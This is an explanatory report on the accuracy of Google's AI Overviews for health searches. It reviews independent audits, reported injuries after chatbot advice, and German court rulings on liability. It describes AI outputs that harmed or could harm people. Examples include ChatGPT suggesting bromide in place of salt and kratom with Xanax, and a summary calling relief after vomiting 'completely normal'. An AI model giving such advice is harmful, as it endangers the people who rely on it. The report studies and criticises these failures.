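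Doctors and news organisations have linked injuries to other AI tools. Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes a 60-year-old man in Washington state who developed bromide poisoning after he used ChatGPT to help him replace table salt. A 19-year-old in California died after combining kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax, a mixture that ChatGPT had told him would help with nausea. In Japan, a man became ill from wild mushrooms that an AI tool had identified as edible. Drummond doesn't attribute any of these cases to Google's summaries.

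Surveys suggest that less dramatic harm may be more common. *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026) reports that in the Canadian Medical Association's survey, people who had followed AI health advice were five times as likely to report harm as those who hadn't. Respondents judged for themselves what had harmed them. People who rely on AI may also be sicker or less able to see a doctor, which could explain some of the difference.

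The association also surveyed 645 doctors in April 2026 (CP24, 2026). Of these, 97% said they had stepped in to prevent harm or deal with its consequences after a patient followed false or misleading health information found online (McGill University's *Expert*, 2026). The question covered everything from social media posts to chatbots, so the result doesn't show how many of those patients had read an AI Overview.

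## How accurate the health summaries are in independent tests

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams measured how often AI Overviews go wrong, which the charities had not done. One team found that 11% of claims lacked support in the cited pages, while another put the figure at about 43%. Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions the teams asked and how they graded the answers.

The most detailed test of health answers is an audit from Northwestern University in Illinois. From 16 to 18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions, with the language set to English and the location to the United States. They took the questions from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released for testing chatbots, each with a marking scheme written by doctors. They left out administrative requests, such as writing up a patient's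 notes, and questions too vague to answer.

They then measured four things:

- how many of the top five ordinary results the summary also cited
- how the cited pages compared with those results on signs of credibility, such as a qualified author
- whether the cited pages supported the statements linked to them
- how well the summary scored on the doctors' marking scheme.

### How often summaries appear

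Google showed a summary for 96.4% of the Northwestern questions, but other studies found lower rates for health searches. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* found summaries on 84% of 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care, searched from New York on 8 and 9 April 2025. In early 2026, the marketing software company SE Ranking found them on more than 82% of 50,807 German health queries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study by Washington University researchers, found them on only 26.6% of 278 health queries in March and April 2026.

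The wording of the queries probably explains most of this. The Washington University team used trending searches, which are often just a few words long. Across all subjects, Google showed a summary for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. It showed one for 3.4% of two-word queries and 58.1% of those with six or more words. The pregnancy audit used only full questions, and half of the Northwestern questions had more than 31 words.

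Google seemed no less likely to answer when the stakes were high. Agnoli and colleagues classed 720 questions as high risk because they involved a possible emergency or an oversimplified answer could leave out something crucial. Their figures show usable summaries for 693 of these, or 96%, about the same rate as for the other questions.

At least in April 2025, Google held back some poor summaries after generating them. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* found 157 summaries in the code of the results pages that readers couldn't see. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the query, compared with about 1% of the visible summaries. Many of the hidden summaries contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

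### The quality of the sources

The Northwestern summaries cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary search results, and the sites they used instead were more commercial. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the top results but only 4.7% of the summaries' citations, and the NHS website supplied 3.1% of the top results compared with 1.5% of the citations. WebMD and Healthline, two commercial health publishers, had larger shares of the citations than of the top results. The biggest source, the US National Institutes of Health, supplied about 12% of each.

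The cited pages scored lower than the top results on four of six credibility measures and about the same on the other two. The differences were small. In the largest, 59% of cited pages had a qualified author or reviewer or came from a recognised institution, compared with 64% of the top results. These measures concern how openly a page describes its authors, dates and funding, so a page can score well and still be wrong.

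*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the summaries cite more credible websites than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible ones than the top three results, which people are most likely to read. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.732 and the first-page sites 0.611. About half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, which lowered the first-page average. When the researchers compared the summaries with only the top three results, the cited sites averaged 0.736 and the top results 0.753. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to from the first-page comparison alone.

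#### YouTube in German health searches

The German study drew attention because YouTube was the most cited website. SE Ranking's *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* reports that YouTube received 20,621 of 465,823 citations, or 4.43%. The German public broadcaster NDR came second with 3.04%. In ordinary results for the same searches, YouTube ranked 11th, according to eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*. Academic journals and government health institutions together made up about 1% of the summaries' citations.

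Google told the Guardian that AI Overviews are designed to show high-quality content from reputable sources, whatever its format. This is partly fair, because hospitals and doctors also publish videos on YouTube. SE Ranking's list of cited sites also favours YouTube, because it counts thousands of channels as one site but each hospital separately. More than 95% of the citations went to sites other than YouTube. Because SE Ranking counted links, its headline figure doesn't show whether the answers were wrong, and the count covers only a single point in time. The company also sells a tool for tracking AI Overviews and benefits from interest in the subject.

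The low share for journals and government sites is more worrying, although it may be specific to German-language searches. In the Northwestern audit, the National Institutes of Health alone accounted for more than a tenth of citations. That audit excluded video links, so it doesn't measure how much American health summaries rely on YouTube.

Social media and shopping sites also appeared in the pregnancy audit. Researchers rated the 144 most common websites by hand and judged 17% of the summaries' citations to those 144 sites low in credibility. The figure was 35% for ordinary results and 9% for featured snippets.

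### Whether the links support the text

To check the links, Agnoli and colleagues divided the summaries into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or a bullet point. About half linked to a page the researchers could use for the check. Another 20.8% were factual statements with no link. Most of the rest were headings or conversational text, and some had links to pages the researchers couldn't open.

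They then used HallOumi, a program from the AI company Oumi that judges whether a document supports a statement. It found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. When two people judged 100 statements by hand, HallOumi turned out to be too strict. It recognised only 76.1% of the statements that the people considered supported, and correctly rejected 90.9% of those they considered unsupported. The researchers used these two rates to correct the result:

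(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 ≈ 56.7%

This estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements. Even at the top of that range, nearly a third of the linked statements would lack support.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports a much better result, with 11.0% of 98,020 claims on all subjects lacking proper support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Health had the lowest rate of unsupported claims among the 19 subjects, about 5%, but the sample included only 74 health summaries. Some of the claims counted as unsupported may have support in social media posts and videos, which the researchers didn't check. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the overall rate would fall to about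 5.3%.

The result of Oumi's own test for the New York Times falls between the two. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that 67% of claims had support. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI collection of difficult factual questions on many subjects.

#### Three definitions of support

The three teams required different things before they counted a claim as supported.

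| Test | Where the support had to be | What the researchers checked | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Any page that the summary cited | Single claims | 89.0% |
| Webb | The passages that Google's links pointed to | Single claims | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | A page linked to that statement | Paragraphs and bullet points, at least half of whose factual sentences needed support | 56.7% |

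Suppose a summary gives the normal range for a liver enzyme and links to page A, but the range appears only on page B, which the summary cites further down. The Washington University team would count the claim as supported, but the Northwestern team would not. If page A contains the range, but outside the passage that Google's link highlights, the Northwestern team would accept the claim and Oumi might not.

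The Northwestern definition best matches what readers find when they check a sentence by clicking the link beside it, while the Washington University definition is better for finding out whether the information has any source at all.

The results also vary with the difficulty of the questions. The trending searches were often about simple facts, such as the date of a sports event. In the Northwestern audit, before any correction, HallOumi found support for 52.2% of statements in answers to the simplest questions and 46.3% in answers to the most complex.

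#### Claims and whole summaries

Some headlines give results for whole summaries, which are much worse than results for single claims. If one of a summary's ten claims lacks support, 90% of its claims pass but the whole summary fails. Webb calls a summary trustworthy only if it answers the question correctly and every claim in it has support. Of 1,609 summaries, 39% met this standard, although 91% gave the correct answer. In the Washington University study, 41.9% of summaries had support for every claim. That is close to Oumi's figure, even though the study's rate for single claims was far better. The figures are close partly because the study's summaries contained about 13 claims each, while Oumi's contained only three.

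Oumi also reported that support worsened as accuracy improved. It ran the test in October 2025, when AI Overviews used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The Decoder reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, but according to Webb's breakdown, those are shares of all the summaries compared, including the incorrect ones. As a share of correct answers, the increase was from about 42% to 60%. The comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could assess a summary in both rounds. The decline in support is fairly clear, but Google may have changed more than the model between the two rounds.

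None of these figures measures whether the information is true. A summary can faithfully repeat an inaccurate page, or give correct advice with a useless link. In the Northwestern audit, better support from the cited pages wasn't associated with better medical answers, perhaps because the model doesn't always write from the pages it cites.

### Accuracy and completeness

The doctors' marking schemes measure the content of the answers more directly. A scheme typically has about 12 criteria. Most add points for something a good answer should include, and about 30% deduct points for something it should avoid. For example, an answer gains 7 points under one criterion for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 points under another for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

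To illustrate the scoring, suppose a summary about a sore throat can earn 7 points for the fact about antibiotics, 5 for listing warning signs and 8 for explaining when to see a doctor, and loses 8 for suggesting leftover antibiotics. A summary that includes only the first two items scores 12 of 20 points, or 60%. If it also suggests leftover antibiotics, it scores 4, or 20%.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checked which criteria each summary met. The summaries received 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. Completeness covers the steps, caveats and warning signs that doctors expect an answer to mention.

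Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and stated errors for 11%. Out of every 100 accuracy points, the summaries lost roughly 41 for omissions and 5 for errors, so the score does not mean that almost half of the information was false. A summary loses the same 7 points whether it never mentions antibiotics or recommends them for a virus. The liver answer's problem was also an omission, since it reportedly gave ranges without making clear whom they applied to.

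Oumi's figure of 91% correct is much higher because each SimpleQA question has one short right answer, and the grader ignored errors in the rest of the summary. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and that its questions are unrealistic, and it prefers its own corrected version. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. This addresses the complaint about mistakes but not the one about unrealistic questions. Few patients look up isolated facts, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how accurate the summaries' health advice is.

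#### Specific errors that doctors anticipated

In the Northwestern audit, a general check found no factually incorrect information in 93.4% of summaries. Yet 22.2% contained at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that doctors had specifically warned against.

The two checks covered different questions. The marking schemes included the general check for only 861 summaries, and at least one specific warning for 2,065. But this can't fully explain the difference in results, because 28% of the summaries that passed the general check also made a claim that doctors had warned against.

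A more likely reason is that a specific warning shows the grader what to look for. In one example, the doctors warned against advice to check a patient's blood level of a drug every two weeks, because the drug can become toxic within days. Regular blood tests sound sensible, so a grader asked only whether the answer contains false information could easily miss the danger. Some harmful advice may not be false, because it is right for most people but dangerous for the person who asked.

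The 22.2%, about 458 summaries, comes only from questions where doctors expected a particular mistake and wrote a warning about it. If none of the other summaries contained a harmful claim, the rate for the full set would be about 13%. The true rate could be higher, because a summary can also contain a mistake that nobody anticipated.

The results differ considerably between types of question.

| Type of question | Score for accuracy and completeness | Summaries with a claim that doctors warned against |
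|---|---|---|
| Possible emergencies | 62.0% | 13.0% |
| Topics where the evidence is uncertain | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Answers that should suit the reader's level of knowledge | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Answers that need the right amount of detail | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Tasks involving health records and data | 35.8% | 16.4% |
| Questions that lack important information | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Advice that depends on local conditions | 19.5% | 18.3% |

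The low score for local advice resembles the British charities' complaint that Google gave patients information meant for another country. But the researchers set every search to the United States, so Google may have had little reason to tailor answers to other countries.

#### Leading questions

Charity staff found some errors by asking leading questions, such as whether drug resistance is a factor in Lyme disease. The pregnancy audit tested the effect of wording by comparing neutral, positive and negative versions of the same question, such as whether infants can have juice, whether it is safe and whether it is unsafe. In 118 sets where all three versions produced a summary, the wording had no statistically significant effect on whether the answer stressed benefits or harms.

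Questions that assume something false are harder for AI Overviews to answer correctly. In 2026 Common Sense Media asked AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode about events that had never happened, including an invented Supreme Court ruling. AI Overviews rejected the false premise about half the time, and AI Mode about 80% of the time. These questions were about news and organisations, so the rates may differ for medical questions.

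### Conflicts with featured snippets

Google has defended AI Overviews by comparing their accuracy with that of featured snippets. In the pregnancy audit, 322 results pages displayed both, and the two gave conflicting information on about a third of those pages (33% in the paper's summary and 32.3% in its detailed results). When the researchers compared only the text that Google had highlighted, which is all a hurried reader might read, the share rose to 40.7%.

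Most conflicts were about numbers. For example, one summary gave a few weeks or months for baby acne to clear up, while the snippet gave a few days to a couple of weeks. Numbers conflicted on 18.7% of the pages and were a particular problem for questions beginning with "when". On another 11.8% of the pages, the answers differed in their conditions or in how serious they made a risk sound.

Direct contradictions between the summary and the snippet were rare, appearing on about six pages (1.8%). In one, the summary warned that feta cheese can be unsafe in pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe foods. In another, the summary described lunch meat as generally safe and advised heating it, while the snippet described deli meat as unsafe. Believing the wrong box could lead to harm, because unpasteurised feta can carry listeria, which can cause miscarriage.

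The researchers recorded the conflicts but didn't decide which answer was right, so their results can't confirm or refute Google's claim that the two features are equally accurate. The summaries did better on relevance, with 96.6% fully addressing the question, compared with 88.7% of snippets.

### Safeguards and urgent help

Only 11% of the summaries in the pregnancy audit advised readers to consult a health professional. Most of these presented the advice as important, and a few mentioned it only as an option. Featured snippets included this advice less often, at 7%.

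Google told the Guardian that its summaries often recommend medical attention, but in April 2025 nearly nine in ten of the summaries in the audit did not. Google could argue that many didn't need to, and there is no agreed standard for when such advice is necessary. A parent who asks when babies can start eating cereal, for example, doesn't always need a doctor. Summaries were more likely to recommend one when the query asked whether something was safe.

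AI Overviews did much better with emergencies. For 413 Northwestern questions that called for a possible emergency referral, 94.9% of summaries directed the person to care with the right urgency. Each of the others, about 21 summaries, could have delayed urgent treatment for a real patient.

Common Sense Media ran mental health searches from children's accounts and published the results in mid-July 2026. It identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a crisis line or medical help. AI Overviews directed users to one or both for 58% of them, and AI Mode did so for 77%. The organisation's minimum standard is 95%.

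| Subject | Prompts | AI Overviews that offered suitable help |
|---|---|---|
| Substance use | 30 | 63% |
| Psychosis | 104 | 47% |
| Eating disorders | 40 | 38% |
| Mania | 32 | 11% |

Results were worse when the tester only hinted at a problem. The feature responded suitably to 71% of explicit statements about suicide but only about half of the indirect ones. Some answers could also have encouraged dangerous behaviour. When a tester who had already searched about weight loss wrote that they felt better after vomiting, the summary called this "completely normal" and explained the biology.

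Several differences help explain the gap between 58% and 94.9%. HealthBench questions mostly ask for help, while many of the mental health prompts were statements from someone who might not recognise the danger. Agnoli and colleagues also graded only the summaries that appeared, whereas Common Sense Media counted some searches without a summary as failures, including several about hallucinations. For these searches, a plain list of results might be safer than a bad answer but is less helpful than a crisis line.

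Google said that the prompts didn't reflect typical use and that it couldn't reproduce many of the results, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*. Failing to reproduce the results is weak evidence against them on its own, because AI Overviews change from one search to the next. The objection about typical use is stronger. Common Sense Media designed its prompts to test crisis responses, so the 58% doesn't describe ordinary health searches, though crisis responses still have to work in the unusual searches where someone needs them.

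### Long questions and AI graders

HealthBench questions are unlike most searches. The liver query the British Liver Trust tried has nine words, while the median query in the Northwestern audit had 31. Some HealthBench items were conversations with several turns, and the researchers joined the user's messages into one long query. Google may have performed poorly on text that few people would type into a search box.

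The researchers checked whether question length affected their findings by repeating the analysis with 1,714 single questions of no more than 44 words. The combined score for accuracy and completeness hardly changed, from 39.3% to 39.6%. The share of supported statements rose from 47.1% to 49.9% before correction. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the poor results, although even these questions were often longer than a normal search.

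Another problem is that doctors wrote the marking schemes for chatbots, which can give longer answers and ask the person for more information. The summaries averaged 283 words, and longer ones scored slightly better. Some of the 78% of completeness points they missed may be due more to Google's choice of a short format than to a lack of medical knowledge. A reader who needed a missing warning is no better off for that, but a short answer could still be useful to someone who goes on to read more.

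The 22.2% figure is also uncertain because an AI model, GPT-4.1, did the grading, using criteria written for particular questions. In a validation test, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more than doctors agreed with each other, but that test used 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. It therefore doesn't directly show how well GPT-4.1 applied the question-specific criteria.

False alarms could matter because one is enough to count a summary as harmful. Suppose a marking scheme contains three specific warnings, and the grader wrongly finds each one in 3% of safe summaries. If the mistakes are independent, the grader would flag 1 − 0.97^3, or about 9%, of safe summaries. It may also miss real errors, which would lower the share of summaries counted as harmful. A sample graded by doctors would show which effect is larger.

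The other teams that used AI graders also checked them by hand, with varying care. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, two people reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 98. Webb describes a check of HallOumi on only 25 accurate summaries. In the pregnancy audit, the researchers graded conflicts and safeguards themselves, which avoided AI grading errors but limited them to a smaller set of answers. Human graders also disagree, particularly about whether two answers conflict.

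The date of each test matters because Google keeps changing the product. The pregnancy searches were run 17 months before the Northwestern ones, and Google replaced the model behind the summaries in between. The low rate of safeguards found in April 2025 may no longer hold, and a change in results between two audits could come from differences in their methods as easily as from Google's changes.

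None of these tests used British searches, so they can't show how often patients in Britain see advice or medicines meant for another country. The Northwestern team found that the summaries often fall short of what doctors want, but it didn't grade the ordinary search results with the doctors' marking schemes, so its findings don't show whether a reader would learn more from the first few links.

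## Who is legally responsible for a wrong health summary

If a search engine links to a page that contains a false statement, the law in many countries holds the page's author responsible first. The search company usually becomes liable only if someone reports the problem and it fails to act. This rule, known as notice and takedown, exists because no company could check every page on the web before linking to it. A newspaper that publishes a false statement in its own words does not have this protection.

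An AI Overview has features of both, because Google's model writes new text from other people's pages. German courts have begun to decide which rule applies, and they don't all agree.

### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in two AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The press covered the ruling on 12 June, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) gives that day as the date of the ruling itself.

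The case was about a company's reputation, not health. A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary complained about searches that combined a company name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. On 20 and 26 January, these searches produced summaries that began with "Yes" and said the business trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded money they had already paid and changed its name to avoid being traced. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publisher.

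The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the search still produced similar accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The summary was later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

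Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had applied that rule to ordinary search results in 2018. The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

- The summaries answered the question in their own words, under their own headings, and advised customers what to do.
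- They included claims that none of the linked pages made.
- Google controls the AI and can compare its text with the linked pages without contacting their authors.
- People need search engines to use the web, but they can manage without AI Overviews.
- Under Google's rule, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, because no other website had made these accusations.

Google also said that users know they must check AI text against the links. The judges answered that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't free its publisher from liability. They compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, which many people read without the article, and added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Studies of browsing support the comparison, since people rarely open the pages a summary cites.

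*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and the court's theory of liability unusual. The judges were open to the idea that Google has to check a statement only after someone complains about it, but they didn't have to decide because the publisher had complained. If later courts adopt that limit, Google could avoid liability by correcting errors promptly. In the liver case, the charities' 2025 report might count as the complaint.

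#### The remedy and the appeal

The court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the accusations. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000, or lead to the detention of its managers. The publisher received no damages. The judges didn't accept that the new summary had solved the problem, because Google's systems could generate the old accusations again and Google had given no binding promise to prevent this.

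TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the decision is provisional and that full proceedings could still end differently. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No decision on the appeal appears to be public.

### Rulings in Berlin and Frankfurt

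Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that named its brands and listed cheaper imitations. The judges held that Google was not presenting the text as its own. In their view, a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI summarises search results and that outside websites determine the content.

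The Berlin case depended on trademark law, which required the company to show that Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication. The company's unfair competition claim also failed, because Google doesn't compete with perfume sellers. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison, argues that the two rulings are compatible because the Berlin answers largely stayed within the linked results, while the Munich ones added accusations and advice. This difference explains the outcomes, but the judges also disagreed about what ordinary users think they are reading.

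In an earlier case in Frankfurt, a group of doctors challenged an AI Overview about penis enlargement, which stated that surgeons sever the hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. Surgeons actually loosen the ligaments that hold it in place. In September 2025 the court rejected the doctors' application because the next lines of the summary described the operation correctly, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*.

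The Frankfurt judges nevertheless wrote that health information must meet especially strict standards of accuracy and clarity. They also accepted that a false AI Overview could unreasonably obstruct other businesses, which German competition law forbids dominant companies from doing. Accounts differ on whether the judges treated the text as Google's own. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the judges left the question open, but PPC Land reports that they rejected Google's attempt to disclaim the text as third-party content.

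### Whether the Munich reasoning covers the liver answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that the Munich reasoning applies to any system that rewrites sources into new statements, including one that answers health questions. Their argument is plausible about whose words those statements are, but it doesn't follow that a patient misled by the liver answer would win a lawsuit.

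The publisher sued to protect its reputation. A patient would have to sue over damage to their health instead, because the summary contains nothing about them. To win compensation in Germany, they would normally have to prove that Google was at fault. The publisher didn't have to, because it asked only for an injunction.

Google would also have a better argument than it had in Munich that the content came from elsewhere. The accusations in Munich went beyond the linked pages, but the liver ranges may have matched a hospital's figures exactly. A patient could reply that the summary changed what the figures meant. "7 to 55 is normal" is a different claim from "7 to 55 is typical for adult men", and if no cited page made the broader claim, Google's system created it by leaving out "for adult men".

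The omission is the hardest part of the legal question. The Munich judges refused to ban one accusation because it didn't appear in either summary and readers could at most have inferred it. Under German case law, a court can prohibit an implied statement only if it is a statement of fact and readers would feel compelled to infer it. Otherwise, the judges explained, speakers would have to predict and reject every possible conclusion, which would restrict free expression too much.

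By that test, a patient could probably show that the liver answer implied its ranges apply to adults in general, because a list that names no group is hard to read any other way. Google could argue that the list doesn't compel the more dangerous conclusion that anyone within the ranges has a healthy liver.

The Frankfurt approach suits the charity's complaint better. If accurate context can keep a sentence from being misleading, a court that reads the whole summary should also notice when that context is missing. But the Frankfurt claim was a competition claim, and that kind of claim would suit a business that had lost customers better than a patient.

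### Which laws could apply in Britain, the EU and the United States

#### Medical-device law

Software can be a medical device in all three places, depending mainly on its intended purpose. That purpose is judged largely by what the manufacturer claims in labels, instructions and advertising. A program sold to interpret a patient's blood results could qualify, but a general search engine usually doesn't, even if patients use it for the same thing.

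A regulator would have to show that Google intended AI Overviews to help diagnose or monitor disease before these rules could cover the liver answer. Google presents them as search summaries and warns that the content is informational. That wouldn't settle the matter if Google's advertising promised medical interpretation. The regulator's argument would still be weak for the disputed query, which was only for a general range that a textbook could also supply. It would be stronger for "is an ALT of 50 normal", where the answer assesses one person's result.

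#### Online safety and platform risk

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, covers search engines, but its main safety duties for search concern illegal content and content harmful to children. A misleading reference range shown to an adult is neither. The Act also made it an offence to send false information, but only if the sender knows it is false and intends to cause harm. Nobody has suggested that Google did either.

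The Act better fits one of Mind's examples, a summary recommending a 500-calorie day, because services must help keep content that encourages eating disorders from children. Ofcom would have to show that the summary encouraged eating disorders and that Google had not taken proportionate steps to protect children from it.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines, including Google's, to assess the risks their services pose to public health and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. To fine Google, it would need evidence of a systemic risk that the company had failed to assess or reduce, but it wouldn't need an injured patient or an illegal statement. A single answer about liver tests is weak evidence of such a risk, and an audit of thousands of health searches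 in EU countries would be much stronger. US federal law imposes no comparable duty.

#### Consumer protection

Consumer law is a promising route in the liver case because it covers misleading omissions as well as false statements. The test under both Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices is whether a practice would mislead an average consumer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices. Regulators would not have to prove under any of these laws that someone became ill.

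In Britain and the EU, the omission must generally be likely to affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy or keep using a product. A patient who cancels an NHS appointment hasn't clearly made one. The FTC would similarly have to show that the missing information mattered to people's choices about a product or service. A regulator might find it easier to challenge Google's own claims about its product. For example, if internal figures contradicted the statement that "the vast majority" of summaries are accurate, the regulator could argue that Google had misled people about the quality of its service.

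#### Negligence

An injured patient in Britain could sue for negligence. They would have to prove that Google owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their injury.

English law sometimes imposes liability for misleading information. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours. She didn't tell him that a nurse would see him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage, and the Supreme Court held the hospital trust responsible. But he was already a patient there, and a court would have to extend the duty considerably to cover everyone who types a question into Google.

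The charities' complaints would help show that Google could have foreseen the danger. Causation would be harder to prove. The patient would have to show that they had relied on the summary, and would need medical evidence that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay reduced a cancer patient's chance of recovery from 42% to 25%. The claim failed because he would probably not have recovered even with prompt treatment. Someone whose liver was already badly scarred when they read the summary could lose for the same reason.

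Product liability law, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, is unlikely to cover wrong health summaries. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. New EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 extend product liability to software, but their preamble still excludes information as such. Lawyers will probably argue over whether an AI answer is software or information.

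#### Immunity in the United States

Another obstacle for American claimants is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. That protection doesn't cover information the service helped to create or develop. DeVerna and colleagues consider it unsettled whether AI summaries are protected, partly because a user's prompt also shapes the text.

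In the liver case, Google could argue that a hospital provided the numbers. The patient would answer that the harm came from Google leaving out the qualification. A court that accepted this would deny Google immunity, but the patient would still have to prove negligence.

Older cases about books suggest that holding Google liable for a wrong summary could be difficult. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But Putnam hadn't written the guide, and a patient could argue that Google had written the summary.

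### Whether regulators acted

No regulator is known to have acted on the Guardian's findings of January 2026. No investigation, warning or fine appears in the press coverage or the charities' later statements, though a regulator could have questioned Google privately. In November 2026 the charities were still asking the British government for safety standards.

The OECD listed the case in its incident monitor, but it has no power to regulate Google. In December 2025, before the Guardian's articles, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, according to PPC Land. That investigation concerns competition, not medical accuracy.

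### Why harm may stay hidden

Most of these legal routes depend on evidence that patients rarely have. DeVerna and colleagues focus on this problem in a paper first released in May 2026 and revised in August. They argue that harm from AI health answers is largely invisible because no record exists outside the company, no public system collects reports, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

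They compare AI advice with ordinary medicine. Doctors record their advice in the patient's file, and a harmful drug can lead to an adverse-event report, which regulators combine with others to find patterns. AI advice rarely produces either record. For example, the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning couldn't retrieve his ChatGPT conversation and never learned exactly what advice he had received.

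*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a case must pass to reach a public incident database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and judge it relevant. If half of all cases passed each filter, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. Slow harms that are hard to attribute, such as untreated liver disease, are among the least likely to get through.

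The argument is strongest for private chatbot conversations. Anyone can run a Google search and save the summary, as the charities did, and several research teams have audited thousands of summaries. Readers can also report a bad one to Google. But outsiders can't see how many people received a particular summary or what they did next.

#### The proposals

DeVerna and colleagues propose measures for companies, lawmakers and users. Their paper doesn't discuss the liver case, so the table adds how each measure might have affected it.

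| Proposal | Possible effect in the liver case |
|---|---|
| Give people access to their own past health exchanges with AI | A patient could show a doctor the exact summary |
| Report and investigate harmful answers as regulators do with drug side effects | Complaints from several patients could reveal a pattern |
| Give independent researchers continuing access to deployed systems | Researchers could count how often the answer appeared |
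| Label AI-generated health content on social media and hold it back until experts have checked it | None, because the answer appeared in search |
| Treat health queries as a separate, riskier category and use only sources vetted by medical bodies | Probably little, if the figures came from a respected hospital |
| Encourage users to be cautious and read the original sources | Some readers might have found the missing qualification |
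| Remove Section 230 immunity for harmful AI health content, and extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance | American patients would find it easier to sue |

They don't think voluntary reporting is enough, because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm. They also warn that legal rights to data can fail in practice. The EU already requires very large platforms to give researchers access, but compliance has fallen well short of the law.

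#### Objections

Cost is the most obvious objection. At the Munich hearing, Google argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it had offered no evidence for this. Software can do part of the work of comparing a summary with its sources. Medical review is more expensive, and a reporting system would also attract mistaken complaints. If people saw 100 million health summaries a day and reported one in 100,000, reviewers would receive 1,000 reports daily. A regulator could limit the work by investigating only serious harms and repeated errors.

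Rules about content raise more serious free expression concerns than rules about records. The Munich judges accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced the text and the feature was mainly a business activity. American courts may give it more protection. A list of approved sources could also suppress legitimate disagreement. For instance, British and American cancer organisations give different advice about fat, and whoever chose the sources would be choosing between them.

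Strict liability rules could also deprive readers of useful answers. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that AI can explain medical language plainly, at any hour, to people who can't easily see a doctor. They cite KFF's survey, in which 65% of people who had used AI for health advice said a major reason was getting information quickly, and 36% said they felt more comfortable asking in private. A company that must pay damages for harmful answers but earns little from each good one may withhold both, or add "see a doctor" to every answer.

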